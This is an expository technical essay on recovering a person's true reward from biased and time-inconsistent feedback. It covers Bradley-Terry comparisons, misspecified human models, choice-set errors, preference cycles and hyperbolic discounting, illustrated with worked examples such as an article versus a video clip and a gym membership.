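# Recovering a person's true reward from biased and time-inconsistent feedback

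## The problem and the two routes to a true reward

Reward learning is a family of AI techniques for working out what a person wants from their feedback, which may be choices between options, ratings, demonstrations of a task or corrections. A learning program uses this feedback to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each step or outcome a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. An AI system then learns by trial and error to behave in the way that earns the most reward. The approach suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define. For example, hardly anyone could write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the more helpful of two answers.

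But people give feedback while tired, rushed, tempted or misinformed, and they may answer the same question differently on Monday morning and on Friday night. The reward function that a program infers from their answers can therefore differ from their true reward, the one that expresses what they want all things considered (if there is one). This is worse than an ordinary measurement error, because the AI system then optimises the inferred reward function, including its mistakes.

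### From comparisons to numbers

Current practice descends largely from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which reported experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. One neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip. Another learned to act in ways that raised the predicted score, and contractors then compared new clips of its behaviour. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

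Getting from choices to scores takes a human model, that is, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their feedback. The standard one is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often. For two options A and B with rewards r_A and r_B it is also known as the Bradley-Terry model, and it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The person picks A half the time if the two rewards are equal, 73% of the time if A's reward is 1 higher, 88% if it is 2 higher, and 98% if it is 4 higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

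The learner runs the formula backwards to get the reward gap from the person's choices. If the person picks A in a share p of the comparisons, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a share of 73% gives a gap of about 1. With thousands of options, the learner adjusts all the reward estimates together until the predicted choice rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. It can recover only the gaps between rewards, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves every predicted choice rate unchanged (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

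The size of the gap in value between two options is inferred from how often the person picks the worse one. Someone who always chose the better option would reveal the order of the options but not how far apart they are in value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They show that Boltzmann-noisy comparisons constrain the reward function more tightly than noiseless ones do, but add that the result depends heavily on the noise having exactly this form. But anything that changes how often a person picks each option also appears in the inferred reward as a difference in value.

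Learned rewards of this kind are widely used, though developers now use other training signals too. Lambert traces the usual recipe for language models to InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. Developers train the model on example answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons of its answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the score the reward model gives. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and by 2026 it is one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the result of the check serves as the reward. Elsewhere, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Often another language model judges the answers instead of a person.

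When the AI company Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training was RLHF on chat data, according to its *Teaching Claude why*. It has since added documents that illustrate its principles and widened its range of training environments, but its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data for reinforcement learning. Recommender systems use a cruder signal. They commonly treat a click as reward, so they rely on what a person chooses at the moment of temptation.

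### An article and a video clip

Suppose an app can show a person either a long article or a short video clip. By the person's true reward the article is worth 1 more than the clip, so put the clip at 0 and the article at 1. In the morning the app asks what the person would like to see that evening. The answers follow the true reward, and the person picks the article 73% of the time. In the evening, with both options on the screen, the clip gets a bonus of 2 simply because it is there and easy. It now stands at 2 against the article's 1, and the person picks the clip 73% of the time. (Economists would usually derive such a pull from a discount curve, as in hyperbolic discounting, but a flat bonus is enough here.)

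Suppose a learner pools equal numbers of morning and evening answers without recording which is which. The article's share averages 73% and 27% to 50%, which the formula converts to a gap of zero. The learner infers that the person is indifferent, though they had a preference at both times of day. The result also depends on the mixture. If nine answers in ten come from the evening, which is closer to what an app that records clicks would collect, the article's share falls to about 32% and the learner infers that the clip is better by 0.78. More data of the same kind would only narrow the estimate around the wrong number. The error wouldn't show up as a poor fit either, because with two options the Boltzmann formula can match any choice rate exactly.

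Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, raises the same concern with a different argument. A 50–50 split can mean that two options are equally good, or that one is much better in a way people fail to notice, but the standard model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. Xing also shows that choices shaped by a steady bias, such as a liking for familiar formats, can fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly across many options, so the fitted reward includes the bias.

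One of two ways to repair the example is to model the flaw. The program records when the person gave each answer, and its human model includes an unknown bonus b for the clip in the evening. If r is the true gap in the article's favour, the morning answers give r = 1 and the evening answers give r − b = −1, so b = 2. The program keeps r for the AI system to optimise and discards b. This is the modelling route, which recovers the true reward by modelling how flawed feedback arises from it. It uses all the answers, since even the evening clicks carry information about r once b is estimated.

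The other fix is to change the feedback. The app stops learning from evening clicks, asks only in the morning, and applies the ordinary Boltzmann model, which returns the right answer of 1. This is the elicitation route, which recovers the true reward by getting feedback that is already consistent with it. The mathematics is easier, but the app gives up most of its data, and someone has to find a time and a way of asking that keep immediate temptation from influencing the answers.

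Both repairs assume that the morning answer is the true one, but the data show only that the article leads by 1 in the morning and trails by 1 in the evening. The evening may add a false bonus of 2 to the clip. Or the morning may add a false bonus of 2 to the article, because people who plan ahead like to think of themselves as readers and forget how tired they will be. In that case the true gap is −1 and the app should show the clip, but the predicted choices are all the same. Xing proves more generally that if the learner may assume any bias in each comparison, the same choices fit every candidate reward function.

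Both routes need a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a mistake. It enters the modelling route when the program selects which term to discard, and the elicitation route when someone decides to ask in the morning. It is easier to overlook in the elicitation route because it is part of a survey's design rather than an equation.

### The two conditions

The division into two routes comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In Appendix A.4 they ask why one should not just assume access to a person's true reward function, and answer that obtaining it through reward learning would take one of two conditions, at the very least approximately:

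1. The reward-learning technique would have to "extrapolate from the time-inconsistent and biased feedback the human provides" and so recover the true reward function.
2. The human would have to give feedback "directly consistent with" the true reward function.

Bias here means any departure from the feedback a person would give according to the true reward. It includes psychologists' cognitive biases, but also hunger, a passing mood and false beliefs about the options. Carroll and colleagues note that current methods may infer that people want clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Under this broad definition, a project must either elicit feedback without bias or correct for the bias it contains. In practice, projects do a little of each. Christiano and colleagues changed the elicitation by asking for comparisons instead of scores, partly because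 people found comparisons easier to give. They also changed the human model to allow a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better clip is.

The elicitation route removes the need to model systematic distortion, but it still requires a model of the person. Feedback consistent with the true reward may be noisy (in the example, the person picks the clip in 27% of the morning answers), and the learner needs a formula to turn choice rates into reward gaps.

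Carroll and colleagues think neither condition is attainable in practice. They object to the modelling route, arguing that the Boltzmann model is plainly wrong about people, that a full mathematical model of human bias looks extremely hard to write down, and that learning the biases from behaviour is impossible in general. They consider the elicitation route even less realisable, arguing that it requires the person to be in something like an ideal state of mind, fully informed, calm and impartial, which no one can reach in the real world. They expect that some gap between learned and true reward will always remain.

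Their case against perfect recovery is strong, and on the modelling side it rests on theorems. But their conditions need to hold only approximately, and their claim about approximate methods is weaker: nobody has a compelling proposal for one that would keep improving with scale. That was a judgement on the state of research in 2024, and research can overturn it. They also doubt that a person has a single true reward function, and adopt the idea for the argument only as "a useful abstraction".

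### Three standards of success

Whether an approximation is good enough depends on what "recovering" a reward function means, and the literature uses at least three standards.

The strictest standard is exact recovery, where the learned rewards equal the true ones. Comparisons rarely allow it, even when the feedback is flawless. A person who values an article at 1 and a clip at 0 makes the same choices as one who values them at 101 and 100. If the learner does not know how consistent the person is, the scale of the rewards is undetermined as well. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) fits rewards jointly with a rationality parameter for each worker who supplied comparisons, and doubling all the rewards while halving all the parameters leaves every prediction unchanged. Skalse and colleagues identify an idealised case in which comparisons fix the reward of every possible step. The noise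 must follow the Boltzmann model at a known level, the data must be unlimited, and the person must make comparisons such as a single step against nothing at all.

A more sensible standard is behavioural equivalence, which allows the learned reward to differ from the true one as long as the best behaviour is the same under both. Multiplying every reward by a positive number preserves the best behaviour. So does potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so that the total over a whole run changes only by an amount fixed at the start. More generally, Skalse and colleagues consider a source of data sufficient for some use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use.

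The standard model does well by this criterion when its assumptions hold. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if people see everything relevant and choose as the Boltzmann model predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant, and therefore the optimal behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that practitioners tacitly assume such an equivalence between the learned and true rewards. However, Skalse and colleagues concede that real data are unlikely to meet the conditions for this result.

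Whether two rewards are equivalent also depends on the setting. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a program infers a reward from demonstrations in one environment, the data may place essentially no constraint on that reward wherever a new environment responds differently to the same actions. Even rescaling a reward can change the result of training. Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so doubling every reward halves the penalty's relative weight.

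The most practical standard is low regret, where regret is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Suppose a podcast with a true reward of 0.9 is also available, and the learner wrongly ranks it just above the article. The best behaviour under the learned reward now differs from the best behaviour under the true reward, so equivalence fails, but the person loses only 0.1. The pooled learner from the example, which chooses at random between the article and the clip, loses 0.5 on average, and a learner trained only on evening clicks loses 1 every time.

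Predicting regret from the distance between two reward functions would be useful, but researchers disagree about how to measure that distance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a measure called EPIC and proves that regret shrinks to zero as the EPIC distance does. *STARC* (2023) argues that this proof defines regret in a way that misses what matters in practice, and that under a worst-case definition, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret.

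A system can also learn to behave well even if the reward it recovers is wrong. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes apprenticeship learning, in which the system performs about as well as an expert by matching the average features of the expert's behaviour. This is of limited use when feedback is biased, because a system that matched the person's evening behaviour would show the clip 73% of the time.

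The modelling route can tolerate more error when the goal is low regret than when it is exact recovery. Suppose a learner has only evening clicks and must guess the size of the bonus. It sees the article trailing the clip by 1 and adds its guess back, so it recovers the true gap of 1 only if the guess is exactly 2. But any guess above 1 is enough for it to choose the article. The margin for error shrinks as the options get closer in value. If the article were truly worth only 0.2 more than the clip, the guess would have to exceed 1.8.

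## How a wrong model of the person distorts the learned reward

Nobody expects ever to have a perfect model of human behaviour, so the modelling route depends on how much error in the human model it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate human model gives a mostly accurate reward, but may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each possibility.

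### Random and systematic errors

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the justification for the Boltzmann model to the principle of maximum entropy, under which one assumes the most random pattern of choices that fits what one already knows. But the model allows only random mistakes, which become rarer when more is at stake and average out over many choices. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that this treats people as noisy but unbiased. They argue that real feedback varies with personality, expertise and setting, and changes as people learn or get tired.

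Systematic errors don't average out. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and a learner has to infer how much she values the finished task. A rational person who wanted the task done would do it on the first day, since waiting gains nothing. Alice values it but procrastinates. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise takes each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't care about the task, and after six days it is very confident of this. When she finally does the work on the last day, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because under its assumptions only extremely noisy behaviour could explain the whole sequence. A second learner that allows for the possibility that Alice overweights the present never becomes confident of the wrong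 answer.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses the same weakness with a human model that allows for consistent bad habits as well as independent slips. This model predicted people's behaviour better than the standard one. The paper concludes that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use the model to infer the correct reward when the reward is unknown. That is right for exact recovery but too strong for low regret, since a poor model can still identify the best option.

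### What a bias can reveal

To measure the damage, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by altering one part of the equation.

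| Part altered | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Better actions are only more likely | Random error (Boltzmann) |
| P | Likely outcomes seem more certain, or good ones more likely | Illusion of control, optimism |
| r | Large amounts are compressed and losses weigh more | Loss aversion |
| The sum of present and future | The largest reward replaces the total | Attention to peaks only |
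| γ | Later rewards count for less, or not at all | Short-sightedness |

The experiments used simulations because an experimenter cannot look up a real person's true reward to check the answer. The test environments were 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions, a grid of ice with holes and two prizes, and a driving simulator in which a car merges into traffic. The learner's score was the probability it finally assigned to the true reward function.

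A learner that assumed the Boltzmann model for a systematically biased person did very badly, and in some cases would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In many cases the learner did much better when it knew the type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming the Boltzmann model.

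A biased person could reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the learner had the right model. Every bias except loss aversion had this effect at some strength in the random worlds. The example of the article and the clip shows how this can happen. Suppose the person makes no random errors. In the morning they always pick the article, which reveals only that the true gap r is above 0. In the evening they always pick the clip, and a learner that knows about the bonus of 2 can conclude that r is below 2. If the bonus varied from evening to evening and the learner knew its size each time, the bonus at which the person switched from the article to the clip would reveal r quite precisely. A learner that didn't know about the bonus would wrongly conclude from the evening choice of the clip that r is below 0.

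In the driving simulator, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four candidate reward functions, so the merge gave almost no information about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed. That behaviour supplied about half of the information needed to tell the four rewards apart.

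In these comparisons, Chan and colleagues gave their learner the correct bias, and obtaining it is the hard part of modelling a person's bias. Their result still means that bias need not destroy information about what a person wants, and that the harm comes from interpreting the behaviour with the wrong model.

### When a small modelling error stays small

Chan and colleagues compared right models of the person with wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how error in the inferred reward grows with error in the human model in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They described a reward function by a list of parameters θ and measured reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measured model error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual choice probabilities agree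 and grows as they differ.

Their first theorem shows that a learner's model of the person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, favouring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann choices, and the person does choose that way unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they give a billion times the usual weight to numbers within a minute interval around 1. The learner observes a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0. Narrowing the interval brings the assumed model as close to the person as one likes, but the reward error stays close to its maximum. The theorem proves that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, there is some possible person who fits the assumed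 model almost exactly and for whom the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the construction puts the bias on exactly the actions that appear in the data. Another reason for doubt is that if the interval is narrow enough for the two models to be close, the person almost never picks a number inside it, so the learner would almost never see the misleading observation.

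Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The guarantee requires the choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in θ, both in reality and in the learner's model. That is, the logarithm of each probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, if raising some reward makes a choice less likely, raising it further must not make that choice more likely again. Many ordinary situations seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a small grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

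The guarantee covers the example of the article and the clip if the possible gaps stay within a fixed range. An unmodelled evening bonus of b lowers the inferred gap by exactly b, so halving the bias halves the error. But even a proportionate error can reverse the learner's choice, as the bonus of 2 did. The guarantee also depends on the constant c, and it weakens as choices become lopsided. For the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking one option. This is 0.25 for an even choice but less than 0.02 when the person picks one option 98% of the time.

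For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself by a multiple of the difference between the true and assumed discount factors. The multiple can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is about 670, which is too loose to be useful in practice, so the experiments are better evidence.

Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing three grids towards a goal whose value the learner had to infer. The people could slip into lava on the way or settle for a nearer, smaller prize. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others undervalued the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad from simulated pilots, some of whom misjudged their engines while others were still learning to fly. In all these tests, the error in the learned reward rose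 gradually with the error in the model of the person.

They then collected flights from ten real people, who tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate these flights and treated it as the person. As they moved the learner's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation, the inferred location of the pad became more accurate.

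This is encouraging, but the tests were easy. Each involved inferring a single number, and the last one moved the model straight towards the correct answer. Progress in psychology is unlikely to be so direct, because it might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out exactly which departures from a human model leave the inferred reward intact, assuming unlimited data.

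The Boltzmann model does fairly well if the learned reward only has to lead to the best behaviour. It succeeds if the person takes the best action more often than any worse one in every situation, however strange the pattern of their other choices. With an evening bonus of 0.5, the person still picks the article 62% of the time. The learner infers a gap of 0.5 instead of 1 but still correctly chooses the article. With a bonus of 2, the person picks the clip more often and the learner fails. It also fails with Alice, because on most days she waits when she should work.

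A stricter requirement is that the learned reward rank all possible courses of action correctly, which matters when an AI system cannot achieve the best one. Under this requirement, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong estimate of how consistent the person is. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error, even under the weaker requirement.

Under every standard model of the person, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what the person's actions lead to can distort the learned reward. However small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be nearly correct. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), having presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

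Suppose a person can walk straight to a destination or take a detour through a café. Any reward function can be changed by adding 990 to the reward for entering the café and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990 now, so the changes cancel and the person behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, so the changes make the detour worth 10 more. A learner that assumes 0.98 gets the same data from this person under both reward functions, even though the two may favour opposite routes when discounted at 0.98. Whatever reward function it infers must therefore be far from at least one of them. If the two discount factors were closer together, larger changes to the rewards would have the same effect.

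The 2024 paper also considers small disturbances of the behaviour. It measures the distance between rewards with STARC, which is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. No human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward is robust to even tiny disturbances under this measure, because they can reverse the ranking learned from a person who is almost indifferent. If the article is better by 0.01, the person picks it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.01, 49.75%, so a disturbance of half a percentage point is enough. Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't help, because large numbers can cancel out, as in the café, and still leave the person almost indifferent.

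### Why the results do not contradict each other

Hong and colleagues guarantee that reward error shrinks as the discount factor becomes more accurate, while Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee is possible. Both are right, because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function would fit the data best if the learner had the correct human model. In the café example, at least two fit equally well, so the guarantee does not apply. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and say they made it to study misspecification separately from ambiguity. Their experiments avoid the ambiguity by leaving only one number unknown.

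The papers also measure error differently, as the nearly indifferent person shows. The inferred gap is wrong by at most 0.02, which is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible error by STARC, because the ranking is reversed. Skalse and Abate have good reasons for rejecting plain distance between parameters, which can be small for opposite rewards and huge for equivalent ones. But STARC reflects losses as a share of the total at stake, which is only 0.01 here, so someone who cares about absolute regret can ignore this case.

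They can't ignore the café so easily, because the losses there can be arbitrarily large. The café is less worrying because hardly anyone has preferences like that. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness covers every candidate reward function, so a single contrived counterexample is enough to rule robustness out. They acknowledge that some of their negative results may disappear if the learner considers only a restricted set of reward functions, but one would then have to be sure that the set contains the true reward. The disagreement is therefore about how much a designer can safely assume in advance about what people want.

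Hong and colleagues' optimism seems reasonable for short tasks with few unknowns. Long plans are harder and can cause trouble even when the rewards aren't contrived. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers the real goal could be right every time, but a minor error in its model of how the person plans could push its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong explanation would then fit the data better.

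### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The shopper made no mistake in comparing the options they saw, so a better model of how people compare options would not correct the robot's inference.

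Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with patches of lava. They varied which routes the person could choose and which ones the robot assumed the person could choose. In most cases, the robot's wrong assumptions about the available routes made no difference to its later performance, and some improved it. The researchers prove that the expected harm is zero if the person would pick the same route from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other.

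Average regret was highest, at about 2.1, when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best route was only in the robot's set. It was 0.2 when the robot's set also contained every route the person could choose. With partial overlap, the person may pick the least bad of several poor routes, and this may be the worst route in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the person likes long routes through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

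Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had many options. This makes the reversal less likely, but it is only a partial remedy, because the peanut robot went wrong by assuming an option the person did not have.

### Comparisons that fit no reward function

Most of these results concern demonstrations, while developers of language models rely more on comparisons between finished answers. Discount factors matter less for comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry model can misrepresent them because it assumes that every answer has a single score, which rules out cyclic preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people do prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison.

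In an example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a cycle in people's preferences makes the fitted scores reverse the average preference between two groups of answers. People comparing answers a, b, c and d prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94%, and c to b 64%. The paper groups a with b and c with d, then averages the log-odds of the comparisons between the groups, weighting each by how often the language model produces the two answers. This average favours a and b, largely because people prefer b to d so strongly, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give a and b the lower average reward. Unlimited data would not change that, because no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The numbers are contrived, so the example shows that a reversal is possible, but not how common it is.

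*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers how much data a learner needs when the Bradley-Terry model is slightly wrong. With a correct model, the number of comparisons needed grows only a little faster than the number of options. If an adversary controls even a small share of the answers, the number needed grows with the square of the number of options, roughly as if the learner had to study every pair separately. As in Hong and colleagues' first theorem, the errors are adversarial, and ordinary human biases may do much less harm. The data requirement in the formula also rises as the adversary's share shrinks, so the formula is a poor guide to how much harm a small bias does.

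Errors in the learner's model of the world are less worrying. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that cannot fully observe the situation and has an imperfect model of how it changes. The resulting error in the features the learner compares stays within a calculable bound. But the proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it does not cover cases where the model of the person is wrong.

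Pooling feedback from people who want different things also distorts the learned reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that paired comparisons alone cannot reveal what the different types of annotator want, and that the learner needs rankings of at least three responses. The same problem can arise with a single person whose preferences change between morning and evening, if the learner pools feedback from both times.

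## Modelling time-inconsistent choices

A learner can model the temptation of a clip by giving it a bonus in the evening, but it would need another bonus for every other temptation. A discount function, which weights each reward by how long the person has to wait for it, can account for many temptations at once. Given someone's discount function, a learner can predict how strongly a clip, a doughnut or an evening off exercise will tempt them, and can try to subtract the effect.

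### Three discount functions

Reinforcement learning normally uses exponential discounting, in which every step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out, and a parameter k controls the steepness. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler version that multiplies the weight of every delayed reward once by a factor β, and then by a factor δ for each step of delay.

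| Discounting | Weight after t steps | Weight lost in the first step | Weight lost in the eleventh step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γ^t | 10% | 10% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 50% | 8% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 1 at t = 0, then βδ^t | 31% | 1% |

The quasi-hyperbolic formula is the most common model of present bias in behavioural economics, according to a review by Ericson and Laibson (2018), *Intertemporal Choice*. Estimates usually put δ close to 1 and β well below it. The review cites a study of household saving and credit-card debt that estimated β at 0.51, and an experiment with tedious tasks that estimated it at about 0.8.

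Both of the curved functions produce reversals. Suppose someone discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100, because the $110 has a present value of only $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they prefer the $110, which is now worth $3.44 against $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and want the $100. (A real person's curve would be much flatter than this, but the reversal works in the same way.)

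Exponential discounting is the only kind that never has this effect. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955. For a person never to change their mind, each extra step of waiting must reduce a reward's weight by the same proportion, whether the step is tomorrow or in ten years. Each weight is then the previous one multiplied by a constant, γ, so the weight after t steps is γ^t. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the multiplier is 1/2 for the first step and 10/11 for the tenth, as Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk*.

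Strotz's result assumes that weights depend on the delay from the present. Ericson and Laibson point out that someone could attach odd weights to particular dates and stay consistent, as long as they used the same weights every time they made a decision.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1. A member then chooses between exercising, at −16, and going home, at 0. Anyone who exercises goes on to enjoy the benefits one step later, at 30. The person discounts by 1/(1 + t), so before buying, the whole plan is worth

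−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than the 0 for going home. But once they have bought the membership, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is still worth 0, so the person who wanted to buy a membership and use it no longer wants to use it.

What the person does depends on how they deal with their own inconsistency, and Skalse and Abate define three types. A resolute person makes the best plan as seen from the start and sticks to it, so they buy the membership and exercise. A naive person starts with the same plan but unexpectedly replans at every step, so they buy the membership and go home. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise and never buys, because a membership they won't use is worth −1. The undiscounted rewards add up to 13 for the resolute person, 0 for the sophisticated one and −1 for the naive one. Under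 exponential discounting, all three types would behave the same way.

Skalse and Abate combine these types with the Boltzmann model to allow for random error. With the same noise as in the earlier examples, a naive person buys the membership 73% of the time, because buying seems better by 1. Members exercise on 27% of occasions, because exercising seems worse by 1. A sophisticated person buys only 27% of the time.

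A learner that assumed exponential discounting would misinterpret both the naive and the sophisticated person. It would see the naive person paying for a gym they rarely used, and infer that the membership itself is worth +1 to them and that exercise, including its benefits, is worth less than going home. The sophisticated person is even harder to interpret, since someone who avoids the gym because they know their own weakness looks much like someone who has no interest in exercise.

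The evidence Ericson and Laibson review suggests that most people are somewhere between naive and sophisticated. In one study of gyms, members on flat-fee contracts effectively paid $17 per expected visit when they could have paid $10 each time. In another, people overestimated their future attendance by one to two visits a week. Students in a third study predicted that they would start revising for an exam about two and a half days later than they thought ideal. They then started about two days later than they had predicted, so they had foreseen only part of their delay. People also seem to forecast other people's procrastination better than their own.

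Some apparently time-inconsistent choices may be due to forgetting. Of every 100 employees in a study of retirement saving, 24 said they planned to save more within two months, but only 3 of those 24 did so within four. Ericson and Laibson suspect that both present bias and forgetting contribute, and warn that models which assume perfect memory can misestimate present bias. A learner therefore can't apply one model of time-inconsistent choice to everyone.

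### Inferring tastes, beliefs and impatience together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that leaves the type open and infers it together with everything else. It considers a large set of possible people who differ in what they value, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount, how randomly they choose, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or not inconsistent at all. For each possible person it works out how likely the observed actions would be, and then applies Bayes' rule:

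P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The last term is the prior, under which all values within fixed ranges were equally likely. The result is a probability for every combination of the person's tastes, beliefs and biases, so it can show when several explanations remain plausible.

In one example, a person looks for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. The person takes the shortest route towards the café, passes the second doughnut branch on the way, and goes in. A consistent person would not do this, because they would have kept walking if they wanted the café and gone to the first branch, which was closer, if they wanted doughnuts. The learner infers that the person either chooses very randomly or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, since they set out towards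 it, but not by enough to walk past the store.

Together, the two choices can put narrow limits on how much the person values the café relative to the doughnuts. Suppose, for illustration, that the nearest doughnuts are 5 steps away at the start and the café is 8, and that the person discounts by 1/(1 + t). They head for the café only if its value divided by 9 is more than the doughnuts' value divided by 6, so the café must be worth more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnuts. Later, when the doughnuts are 1 step away and the café is 3, they give in only if the doughnuts' value divided by 2 is more than the café's divided by 4, so the café must be worth less than twice as much. A consistent person who went to the café would have given the learner only a lower limit.

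Evans and colleagues also considered someone who takes a longer route to the café, one that avoids the second doughnut branch. A sophisticated person would do this to escape temptation. But the route also leads towards the noodle shop, which is closed. If the person thought it was open, they may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The learner keeps both explanations and records how the person's belief about the shop and the value they place on noodles depend on each other. If the person very likely thought the shop was open, they probably also valued noodles highly. If they knew it was closed, the route gives no evidence of how much they value noodles.

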